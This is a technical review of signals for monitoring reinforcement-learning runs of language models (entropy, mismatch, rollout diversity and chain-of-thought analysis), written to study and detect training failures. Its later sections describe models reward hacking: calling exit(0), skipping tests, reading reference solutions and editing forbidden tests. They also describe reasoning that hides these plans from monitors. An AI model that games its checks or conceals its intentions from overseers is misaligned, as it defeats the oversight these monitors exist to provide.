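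Standard GRPO assumes that the rollouts come from the policy it is updating. A mismatch gives some tokens slightly too much weight in the update and others too little. Dong and colleagues argue that systematic errors of this kind push training in a direction that increases the mismatch, which makes the errors larger. They tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. In a setup that had been stable, they gave unlikely tokens 20% more weight, and the mismatch began to grow. Random changes in weight that averaged out did not have this effect.

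Early in the runs with altered weights, the mismatch was already growing noticeably while entropy and gradient size still looked normal. All three were abnormal by the time training collapsed. Dong and colleagues conclude that mismatch is often the earliest sign of an impending collapse.

They inferred this order by looking at curves. They set no alarm threshold and don't report how many steps of warning it would give, and their clearest example is a run they had destabilised themselves. The result may also be specific to mixture-of-experts models. The mismatch rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266 in their mixture-of-experts model, but only from 0.0106 to 0.0108 over the same number of updates in a 7-billion-parameter model without experts.

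In other studies, mismatch grew alongside other signs of instability rather than before them. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B-Base, a dense model, mismatch grew and validation accuracy collapsed at about the same time, near step 300. *LongCat-Next* describes mismatch, entropy and gradient size as rising together.

Mismatch is useful to track on a plateau because it can be measured from failed rollouts alone. However, the feedback that Dong and colleagues describe works through the advantages, so it cannot operate while every advantage is zero. A low, steady mismatch during a run of failures therefore does not guarantee that training will remain stable once rollouts start to succeed.

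### Gradient norm on a plateau

The gradient contains one number for each model parameter. Its norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of these numbers, measures the overall size of the gradient from a batch. On a plateau, a norm near zero usually means that almost every group received uniform rewards and that no other term in the update contributes much.

Uniform rewards can also come from a policy that has stopped varying its answers. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run with groups of four responses in which entropy crashed within a few steps. From step 21 on, the responses in each group were nearly identical. The reward-driven loss was exactly zero, and the gradient norm fell from about 0.15 to 0.003. The remaining gradient probably came from the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which also pulled entropy back up. The final entropy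 was 1.27, close to the values in the three previous rounds of training, so checking only the final entropy would not have revealed the failure.

A near-zero gradient norm is not enough to tell a dead run from a slow one, because a run that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts also has no successes in most steps. With 768 attempts per step, about 39 steps in a row without a success would make that rate implausible, but a rate of one in 100,000 would still be quite possible.

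The gradient norm in the slow run occasionally spikes when an attempt succeeds, but the reward log already records that success. The norm adds little information beyond a count of groups with mixed results, and it also responds to entropy bonuses and other penalties. Under the DAPO recipe, which filters out zero-variance groups, the norm may not fall to zero during a plateau, and the sign to look for is a high number of discarded groups.

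A large gradient norm is just as ambiguous. *Beyond Precision* reports that the norm grew during training, even though the useful part of the gradient should shrink as a model fits its data, and concludes that noise increasingly dominated the gradient. During a plateau, a rising norm could mean that successes are becoming more common or that training is becoming unstable.

### Predicting a collapse or a jump

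According to the practitioner's guide *What Broke & Why*, these signals give warning 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. Studies with published timings show less warning, with entropy and mismatch mostly rising at the same time as the collapse. Dong and colleagues saw an early rise in mismatch, but it has no measured lead time. Mismatch is the best candidate for an early warning in mixture-of-experts models, but in other models these signals are better at confirming a collapse than at predicting one.

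Rising entropy can also be a false alarm. YSS and colleagues chose training settings known to collapse, so their baseline runs can't show how often entropy rises in a run that stays healthy. In the run that Wu and colleagues studied, entropy rose a lot early on, then levelled off without the run breaking down. Low entropy can be a false alarm for collapse too, since the runs of Cui and colleagues reached near-zero entropy and stopped improving but didn't collapse.

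None of these studies shows entropy, gradient norm or mismatch predicting a jump from near-zero reward, but their runs mostly earned rewards from early on, so they hardly tested the question. Average entropy is also unlikely to be a useful predictor. Suppose success depends on a single choice in a 500-token response, and the chance of choosing correctly rises from 0.1% to 1%. The entropy of that choice increases from 0.008 to 0.056, but the average over the response increases by only about 0.0001, which ordinary variation between batches would hide. Entropy would change visibly only once the correct choice had become common, and by then the reward curve would also show the jump.

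## Diversity among sampled attempts

Policy entropy measures uncertainty one token at a time, so it cannot distinguish a model that rephrases the same mistake from one that makes many different mistakes. Comparing the attempts within a group can reveal the difference without extra rollouts.

Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at each of two problems, and all sixteen attempts are wrong. It gives eight different answers to the first problem and the same answer eight times to the second.

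| | Eight different answers | One answer eight times |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of every attempt | 0 | 0 |
| Distinct answers per wrong attempt | 1 | 0.125 |
| Entropy of the answers | 2.08 | 0 |
| Estimated chance that the next answer is new | near 100% | near 0% |

The last row uses the Good–Turing method, which estimates the combined probability of all the answers that have not appeared as the share of attempts whose answer occurred exactly once. The correct answer is one of those that have not appeared, so its probability can't exceed their combined probability. This is why variety among failures can be informative. On the second problem, the estimate suggests that success is unlikely, but it is rough with so few attempts, since eight identical answers are still compatible with a 31% chance of a different one. On the first problem, the estimated combined probability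 is high, but the correct answer may account for none of it.

GRPO ignores this difference. A graded reward could use another kind of variety, which is how much of the task each failed attempt completes. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) scores failed attempts by the share of subtasks they complete. If half of all failures complete no subtask and half complete one, eight failures all get the same score less than 1% of the time. Near-duplicate attempts are a handicap even when some succeed. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) points out that the verifier can compare only the alternatives that the policy sampled.

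### Wrong answers as a predictor of improvement

One competition problem asks for the sum of all radii at which a circle with a given centre touches a parabola. The radii are 9 and 41, so the answer is 50. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, sampled 32 attempts from Qwen3-8B. Nine attempts kept only the radius 9, four kept only 41, and six found one radius, also counted its negative, and answered 0. These three wrong answers came from different misreadings of the same calculation.

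To test whether such variety predicts learning, they sampled 32 attempts at each problem in six competition sets and divided the number of distinct wrong answers by the number of wrong attempts. They trained the model with the DAPO recipe on other problems and checked which competition problems it solved more often after training. The model improved on about 80% of the problems in the quarter with the most varied errors. Among problems the model had never solved in its 32 attempts, the improvement rate also rose with the diversity of wrong answers.

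The result for never-solved problems is more relevant to a plateau and more trustworthy. In the full set, a problem with only one wrong attempt automatically gets the maximum diversity score of 1, so the measure partly reflects how easy a problem is. This doesn't affect never-solved problems, which all have 32 wrong attempts. There are few of these problems, though. Four of the six sets had 64 in total, so each quarter probably held about 20.

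Some of the apparent improvement may also be luck. A problem with a true success rate of 2% has about an even chance of yielding no successes in 32 attempts, and then a 48% chance of yielding at least one in the next 32, even if the model has not changed. Such problems probably have varied wrong answers too, so wrong-answer diversity may indicate a small ability that the model already has. That would still be useful on a plateau, but the study compares only the start and end of a run that was earning rewards throughout, so it does not show how far in advance diversity would signal a rise in reward.

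The measure assumes that different answers come from different reasoning. Liu and colleagues checked this on 127 problems by asking another language model whether pairs of failed solutions had the same fundamental error. On 94% of the problems, pairs with the same answer shared an error more often than pairs with different answers. The judge model's input probably included the final answers, which could have influenced its judgments. In a second check that didn't use a judge, solutions with the same wrong answer also shared more three-word sequences.

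They then changed the training so that common wrong answers received a larger penalty than rare ones. Of the 64 never-solved problems, the model solved 30 at least once after this training, compared with 22 after DAPO alone. Two smaller models also solved more. This is better evidence than the correlation that diversity helps, but it doesn't extend to a complete plateau, because the method scales its adjustment by the average size of the wrong attempts' advantages, which is zero when the whole group fails.

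### How the loss of diversity spreads

Attempts at a problem can become less diverse even when that problem gives no reward-driven update, because updates from other problems change the same model parameters. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, trained two models with seven and eight billion parameters on mathematics questions. For each question, they counted the distinct answers sampled since the start of the run and compared this with the count from an equal number of attempts by the original model.

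On questions that were still unsolved, the models in training produced fewer distinct answers than the original models. Part of this gap may come from the questions themselves, because the two sets of unsolved questions were not identical. As a model concentrates on one answer to the questions it can solve, it also becomes more repetitive on the rest, which Song and colleagues call the "transfer of diversity degradation". The models in training solved new questions faster at first, but eventually they had solved fewer training questions than the original models with the same number of attempts.

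Other studies also found that the loss of diversity spreads across prompts. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) grouped 256 responses to each question by final answer and found that training made the answers more uniform at every difficulty level, including on questions the original model almost never solved. On hard questions, the trained model often settled on a wrong answer. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) counted three-word sequences of symbolic reasoning that kept recurring across a model's responses to the same prompt. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 on training prompts and from 840 to 3,476 on prompts outside the training set.

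In a run with both easy and hard prompts, success on the easy ones can therefore make a first success on the hard ones less likely. This cannot happen if every prompt fails, but it can continue while a test score is flat. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which average accuracy on two hard tests went from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th passes over the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. With updates restricted to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above that of the original model. This was possible because a failure in their set-up scores −1 and produces an update even when the whole group fails, whereas standard GRPO makes no update from such a group.

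A monitor should track diversity on a fixed set of unsolved prompts. In the GRPO runs of Song and colleagues, eight attempts gave an average of 2.3 distinct answers on solved questions and 4.8 on unsolved ones. If the solved share rose from 50% to 80%, the overall average would fall from 3.5 to 2.8 even if diversity within each set stayed the same. Liu and colleagues report that the number of groups with at least two different wrong answers fell from 182 per step to as low as 54 under DAPO. Some of that decline must also reflect success, because a group with fewer than two failures can't be included.

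### What counts as a different attempt

| Measure | Two attempts differ if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers | Their final answers are not equivalent | Different reasoning can end in the same answer |
| Word sequences | They use different short runs of words | Rewording counts as variety |
| Structural fingerprint of code | Their control-flow keywords differ or come in a different order | Conditions and values don't count |
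| Judged approach | A person or model sees a different method | Judging costs money, and a policy can learn to fool the judge |

When answers are numbers, the number of distinct final answers is the easiest measure to compute, but it ignores the reasoning behind them. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of failed attempts contain reasoning on the way to a correct solution, which a count of final answers would miss. For programs, which have no single final answer, Liu and colleagues use the type of error. This puts every program that runs but returns a wrong result into one class, so a group of such programs would look uniform even if each had a different bug.

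Text-based measures of diversity can move in opposite directions for the same model. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), one method meant to increase diversity raised the share of distinct equations on MATH-500 from 0.42 to 0.99, while a score for distinct word sequences fell from 0.48 to 0.33. Sound solutions to the same problem normally have some equations in common, so a share near 1 is suspicious in itself.

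Embeddings, which represent a whole text as a list of numbers, make different reasoning look alike. Liu and colleagues compared 403 pairs of solutions with different answers, and 76% of the pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95. One wrong step changes the answer but hardly changes the vocabulary or topic.

In *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure the diversity of sampled code by its control flow. They strip the comments from each program, written in the hardware language Verilog, and keep only the control-flow keywords, such as "if" and "case", in order. Diversity is the number of distinct keyword sequences divided by the number of attempts. In two GRPO runs of about 500 steps, with 32 attempts per prompt, diversity stayed between about 0.34 and 0.37, or 11 to 12 distinct sequences per prompt.

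Over the same runs, accuracy on a separate test rose from 64.5% to 71.8% in one and from 67.1% to 73.1% in the other, and a growing share of the failures were programs that compiled but did the wrong thing. The fingerprint measure reflected neither change, perhaps because a fix can leave a program's keywords and their order unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a counter that should run from 0 to 9 fails if it resets on reaching 10 and works if the condition is changed to 9. A flat fingerprint score is therefore weak evidence about whether a model is learning, though these runs were already earning rewards and so do not test the measure on a plateau.

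### Varied wording with fewer approaches

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that surface variety can mislead. It counts how many different approaches a model uses. Two solutions differ in approach if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or view it differently, for example with coordinates instead of classical geometry. GPT-5.2 sorted the solutions by approach. It agreed with human labels on 85% of 80 test pairs, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 80%.

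Lee and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 for 100 steps with plain GRPO and with methods that also reward diversity. The table gives the average number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| With a reward for varied wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| With a reward for distinct equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |
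| With a reward for distant embeddings | 1.85 | 1.51 |

Rewarding varied wording and distinct equations preserved both, but the trained models still used fewer approaches than the untrained model. In four of the six cases with a diversity reward, they also used fewer than models trained with plain GRPO. Between steps 25 and 100, 80.6% of the gain in varied wording came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach but worded it differently.

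Rewarding the number of approaches counted by a judge model did not work either. The count fell by 18% when made by the smaller model that served as judge during training, and by 38% when made by GPT-5.2, which was not used in training. The policy had apparently learned to produce differences that only the training judge recognised. A measure of diversity is therefore more trustworthy if the training does not reward it.

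Judging costs about $7 for up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems, which is affordable for occasional checks. However, Lee and colleagues sorted only correct solutions, and a zero-reward plateau has none. The judge that Liu, Xu and colleagues used to compare errors could be a starting point for sorting failures.

### What rising diversity means

If wrong answers become more varied during a plateau, the policy may be exploring new methods or may have started to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A policy that picked one at random on each of eight attempts would give eight different answers about 97% of the time and be right once in a thousand attempts. It would look almost perfectly diverse if measured by the number of distinct answers.

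Song and colleagues note that a policy could give the same set of distinct wrong answers every time it returned to a question. Each group would get the maximum diversity score, but the cumulative number of distinct answers would stop growing. Tracking both numbers would reveal the repetition.

Sampling new answers may not lead to useful learning. When Song and colleagues added a bonus for rarely given answers, their models solved more training questions, but test results did not improve consistently. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a higher sampling temperature and larger groups cut the share of zero-variance groups from about 15 in 16 to 3 in 16, but held-out performance remained flat through 250 iterations. How a run adds variety also matters. In small-scale runs in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), an entropy bonus and a novelty bonus reached the same best pass@32 of 28%, but the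 entropy-bonus run peaked at step 5 and then got worse, while the novelty-bonus run was stable through step 20.

Falling diversity is also ambiguous, because a policy's attempts become more uniform whether it converges on an exploit or a legitimate method. None of these studies tests diversity as a warning sign of reward hacking.

One form of incoherence is measurable without any correct answers. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe models whose reasoning varies from one attempt to the next but no longer depends on the prompt. They call this template collapse. If X is the prompt and Z the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

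H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z|X) measures the variety among attempts at one prompt, and I(X;Z), the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt. Suppose a model has four lines of reasoning and there are two equally common prompts. If it uses all four equally often on both prompts, H(Z|X) is 1.39 nats and I(X;Z) is 0. If it uses a different two for each prompt, equally often, both are 0.69 nats. Attempts at each prompt are more varied in the first case, but the reasoning does not depend on the prompt.

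To estimate this dependence, Wang and colleagues calculate the probability of each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch, then count how often the true prompt gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, a model that ignored them would score about 1.6%. A related estimate had a modest rank correlation of +0.39 with final performance, but the correlations for entropy were weaker, between −0.11 and −0.14.

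They attribute template collapse to groups with little variation in reward, where the penalty for drifting from the reference model and the entropy bonus dominate the update. These terms push every response in much the same way, whatever the prompt. A zero-reward plateau is therefore a likely place for template collapse if either term is switched on. The test can be run there because it works on failed attempts alone.

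## What the chain of thought reveals

Diversity measures show whether attempts differ but ignore most of their content. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before each answer, and failed attempts provide as much text as successful ones. Changes in this text might predict learning or reveal that the model is exploiting the verifier. There is good evidence that they can reveal exploitation, but very little that they can predict learning.

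### Longer responses and reflective words

The best-known changes happened during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's responses grew steadily longer over 10,400 steps. The combined count of ten words chosen as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", also rose to five to seven times its initial level. The count was not adjusted for response length, so longer responses alone could explain much of the rise. The list also includes "but" and "however", which are common in any argument.

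The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Accuracy and response length both jumped at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. They attribute the jump to this change, so the earlier uses of "wait" were probably not a warning of it. The model could also solve some AIME problems before training began, so the run did not start from a plateau near zero.

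Reinforcement learning may not have introduced reflection to R1-Zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that became R1-Zero after reinforcement learning. The base model already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and went back to check its work. R1-Zero did this more often, but more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

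Liu and colleagues also trace some of the growth in length to GRPO itself, which in its original form divides each response's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. With one success in a group of sixteen, each failure has an advantage of −0.25, which is −0.0005 per token for a failure of 500 tokens but only −0.00005 for one of 5,000. The update discourages long failures less, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Removing the division stopped this growth. If every attempt fails, the advantages are zero and the bias has no effect, but on a plateau with occasional successes, responses could get longer without any improvement in reasoning.

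*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models that did not use the word, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens in 17 of them. Models usually picked up the word from training data. Of 14 models that did not use it before training on written-out reasoning, 13 adopted it.

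| Run | Accuracy, before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 10.8%, 91.4% | 0, below 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B (the exception among the 18) | 71.2%, 79.0% | below 0.01, 0.29 |
| OLMo-3 7B, released recipe | 52.3%, 84.9% | 5.1, 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, first taught to write "wait" | 41.0%, 77.6% | 7.5, 0 |

Accuracy rose in all four runs, while the word "wait" stayed almost absent in one, became more common in two and disappeared in the last. Its frequency depends on the training recipe as well as the starting model. When Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base model with their own GRPO settings for 400 steps, "wait" became slightly less common, whereas it had become more common by the same point in the released run. A count of reflective words is therefore weak evidence of learning unless it is compared with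 a run that used the same model and recipe.

A test of what the word responds to is more informative. Kou and colleagues gave the model the first few steps of a correct solution, or the same steps with one arithmetic error, and checked whether a word of revision followed within two sentences. In the OLMo-3 run, "wait" followed 47.1% of the faulty openings before reinforcement learning and 73.7% after it. It also followed 19.9% of the correct openings before and 25.4% after. In signal detection theory, the separation between the two cases is

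d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. It rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so the model's "wait" had become a better indicator of an error, although it was also more frequent when nothing was wrong. The test needs no successful attempts, so someone could run it at zero reward. Whether d′ would rise before the reward did is unknown, because this model was already earning reward.

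Asking a language model to label reflection is riskier. On 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 run, one such judge put the rate of genuine revisions at 26.0% before training and 12.9% after, while a panel of human experts put it at 1.3% and 15.9%. The judge got the direction of the change wrong, even though it agreed moderately well with the experts on individual sentences.

None of these studies found that the text changed before reward jumped, but they were not designed to look for this, and their models mostly earned reward from early on. The closest example is an early sign of harm in the run described earlier that trained on a single geometry problem, where responses became much shorter before test accuracy fell.

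### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A model's reasoning can change without affecting its answers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, test for this by cutting the reasoning off after each token and making the model answer at once. Let p_k be the probability of its original answer after k tokens of reasoning, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. The causal importance of the reasoning is

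CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If the model is as sure of its answer before reasoning as after it, CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second half, CIR is about 0.27, using base-2 logarithms.

A second measure, sufficiency, measures whether the reasoning makes sense to an outsider. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the text and give the rest to another language model, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if that model reaches the same answer both times. This standard is lenient because reasoning can meet it with some steps missing.

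When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on each of 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, causal importance fell in 19 tasks and sufficiency in 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 in 18. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a matrix transformation task, for example, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results.

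Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this version was on average about 5 points more accurate than the one trained to reason. On the other tasks, the reasoning version was 18 points more accurate. So on some tasks the written reasoning contributed nothing to what the model had learned, and a monitor that searched it for signs of learning would miss them.

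The researchers chose tasks the model could already partly solve, so the results include a mild stall but not a zero-reward plateau. On eight tasks with low scores on both measures, accuracy levelled off near 30% and causal importance fell from about 0.1 to 0.05. When the model was first trained on 64 explanations from a stronger model, causal importance reached about 0.4 during the later reinforcement learning, and accuracy ended well above 30%. Low causal importance during a stall may therefore mean the model has not learned to use its reasoning on that task. Rewarding causal importance or sufficiency directly is a weaker remedy, because it did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks where the model started near zero.

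### Reading rollouts for reward hacking

When a model hacks its reward, its chain of thought often contains the plan. Engineers can prompt a second language model to read each rollout, including the reasoning, commands and final output, and flag attempts to pass the check without doing the task. They then plot the share of flagged rollouts, read some of them and fix the flaw that allowed the hacking.

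In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) monitored the chain of thought of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model during a live training run. The model had to add features to a codebase so that all its unit tests passed. The monitor was GPT-4o, a less capable model, with a simple prompt.

During the run, the model discovered two hacks that worked in nearly every environment. One called exit(0) to quit before all the tests had run. The other raised an exception that made the testing software skip tests. Both leave recognisable strings in the code, so the researchers could find them with a text search and count how many the monitor had caught. They compared this monitor with a second copy of GPT-4o that saw only the actions and outputs.

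| What the monitor reads | Exit hacks caught | Skipped-test hacks caught | Overall recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Recall is the share of hacks that the monitor flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were one of these two hacks. The monitor missed 5% of the hacks when it could read the reasoning and 40% when it could not. The figures understate its precision, because a flag on any other kind of cheating counts as an error. But precision was high partly because the two hacks were common, and the same monitor would raise more false alarms per hack early in a run, when hacks are rarer.

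The monitor also found hacks that worked only on particular problems. In one case, the model wrote that a real solution would be hard and that the tests examined only one function, so it considered making that function always return "true". In others, it decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution, read the expected values from the test files, or wrote its own version of a software library to replace the functions that checked its work. A text search could have found these hacks only if someone already knew what to look for.

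Baker and colleagues say little about how early the monitor gave warning. It flagged the skipped-test hack before the research team noticed it, but the team caught the exit hack at the same time as the monitor. A second experiment suggests that the first hacks are the hardest to catch. The researchers trained a less advanced model in environments where it could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. A monitor that read only the reasoning eventually caught nearly all the cheating, but its recall was lower earlier in training because the model did not yet state its plans so openly. In some early hacks, the reasoning did not mention an exploit.

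In both experiments, hacking spread because it earned reward. A run whose reward stays flat near zero cannot contain many successful hacks, and if one rollout in a thousand earns reward, a person can read all of those that do. In such a run, a monitor is more useful for finding failed hacks, which the reward log records as ordinary failures. Baker and colleagues do not measure how often failed hacks come before successful ones.

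Penalising whatever the monitor flags can teach a model to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving, so OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends against strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

### Hacks that the reasoning does not mention

A model can also exploit a flaw while appearing to work through the problem. Suppose the correct answer to a mathematics problem happens to match its number in the problem set. A model that has learned to copy the number might write a page of plausible algebra, make a mistake in it and still give the correct answer.

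*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) looks for such hacks with a method called TRACE. The method is based on the idea that exploiting a loophole is usually easier than solving the task, so a hacking model can earn the reward after little reasoning. TRACE cuts the reasoning off at several points and makes the model answer. For mathematics, it samples five answers at each point and records the share that the verifier accepts. The score is the area under the curve that plots this share against the fraction of reasoning kept.

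Here is an invented example with five cuts:

| Reasoning kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Copied answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |

The calculation resembles the causal importance score, except that it tracks whether the answer earns reward instead of whether it matches the final answer. The difference matters when many answers can exploit the same flaw. In one test environment, the verifier accepted any negative number, so a hacking model might give a different negative number at each cut and earn reward for all of them.

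Wang and colleagues planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks and trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters until the models exploited them. One model that had learned to copy the problem number scored 75.2% when the number was the answer, 19.6% when the number was removed and 1.3% when the number was wrong. A model trained without the loophole scored about 27% in all three cases. The next table compares TRACE with a language model that monitored the reasoning, using 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for code. It gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect detector.

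| Planted loophole | Text monitor | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answer given as the problem number | 0.52–0.76 | 0.88–0.96 |
| Mathematics, any negative number accepted | 0.39–0.83 | 0.88–0.96 |
| Code, solution included in the prompt | 0.05–0.16 | 0.59–0.65 |
| Code, any program containing "else" accepted | 0.46 | 0.59 |

The ranges cover models of different sizes. These tests compared hacked responses from one model with honest responses from another, which is easier than telling them apart within a single run. But TRACE also had an F1 above 0.8 soon after hacking appeared when only a quarter or half of the training problems had a loophole.

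TRACE detected hacking only after it began. In the runs that Wang and colleagues followed, its score rose sharply once the model started to hack and stayed low in models with no loophole. Response length and drift from the starting model changed similarly in both kinds of run, so neither would have revealed the hacking.

The scores can also help find a loophole that nobody has noticed. In a run where a quarter of the problems were numbered with their own answers, Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two clusters by TRACE score and prompted a language model to describe what set the high-scoring problems apart. Its output identified the number at the start of each one and attributed it to textbook origins. That was enough to direct an engineer to the flaw. When the researchers sorted the responses by the text monitor's verdicts instead, the language model did not find the flaw. Wang and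 colleagues had planted this loophole, and a subtler one might be less obvious.

A model may reach its answer early for legitimate reasons. Wang and colleagues found that models relied less on their reasoning when trained on multiple-choice questions or logic puzzles with few possible answers. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning ended up barely affecting the answer in 18 of 40 tasks, and TRACE might flag a model that had learned such a task legitimately. TRACE also doesn't work if the model stops writing reasoning, as one small model did on the "else" loophole.

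If no answer earns reward during a plateau, the method also gives every failed rollout the same score, because the curve is zero at every cut. Wang and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the model's average score before training, which would be near zero too, so the first honest successes could trigger false alarms. A threshold based on similar problems that the model can already solve honestly would probably work better.

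### Whether training makes reasoning harder to monitor

All of this depends on the model continuing to write reasoning that a monitor can use. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed this property, called monitorability, through 800 steps of GRPO on two models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. Most of their tests add a hint to a problem and ask another model to detect its influence from the reasoning. The score is

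monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

| Training data | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
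| All four | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Most of the improvement came early, though the early figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps and so include some lucky measurements. Training the larger model on science made its reasoning harder to monitor on code problems and on a test for deliberately poor performance. Accuracy and monitorability did not reliably improve together.

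Training on very hard problems produced almost no improvement in monitorability compared with training on moderately hard ones, and the reasoning was less monitorable on harder test problems. A model stuck on difficult tasks may therefore be harder to monitor than these averages suggest. Xiong and colleagues link the gains in monitorability mainly to lower entropy and more attention to the prompt, and found no sign that answers depended more on the reasoning after training.

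At a much larger scale, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some resemble the hint tests. Others test whether a monitor can tell which steps a model took to solve a problem, or whether its output has some property such as reward hacking. In two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI cautions that two runs are a small sample and that much larger runs could still reduce monitorability.

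That result applies to training in which the reward does not grade the reasoning, but developers have sometimes graded it by mistake. OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that the models assigning rewards had seen the chains of thought in some training for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a similar accident at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

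Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined OpenAI's evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The grader that accidentally saw the reasoning scored 1.5% of the rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Seeing the reasoning did not measurably change the grader's scores, and results on the monitorability evaluations stayed fairly constant over the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and saw no effect on monitorability.

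The reviewer largely accepts OpenAI's conclusion but points out that these tests could fail to detect that the model had stopped mentioning something it rarely mentioned before. Suppose the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, or 15 in every million overall, and the grader penalized each mention. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without any change in the evaluation results. The reviewer puts the chance of this general kind of harm at perhaps 3%. The same limit applies to a monitor that looks for the first signs of a hack, since those are also rare.

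It is possible to predict which rewards on the chain of thought will make it harder to monitor. A reward for writing in capital letters does not make monitoring harder, because the model can still write out a plan to cheat in capitals. A penalty for mentioning cheating conflicts with an outcome reward that the model can earn by cheating, because the model can satisfy both only by cheating without saying so. In experiments with code backdoors and with tracking the results of coin flips, monitoring got worse under conflicting rewards but not under the others. A length penalty caused a conflict in the coin-flip task, where it led the model to use abbreviations that hid what it was tracking.

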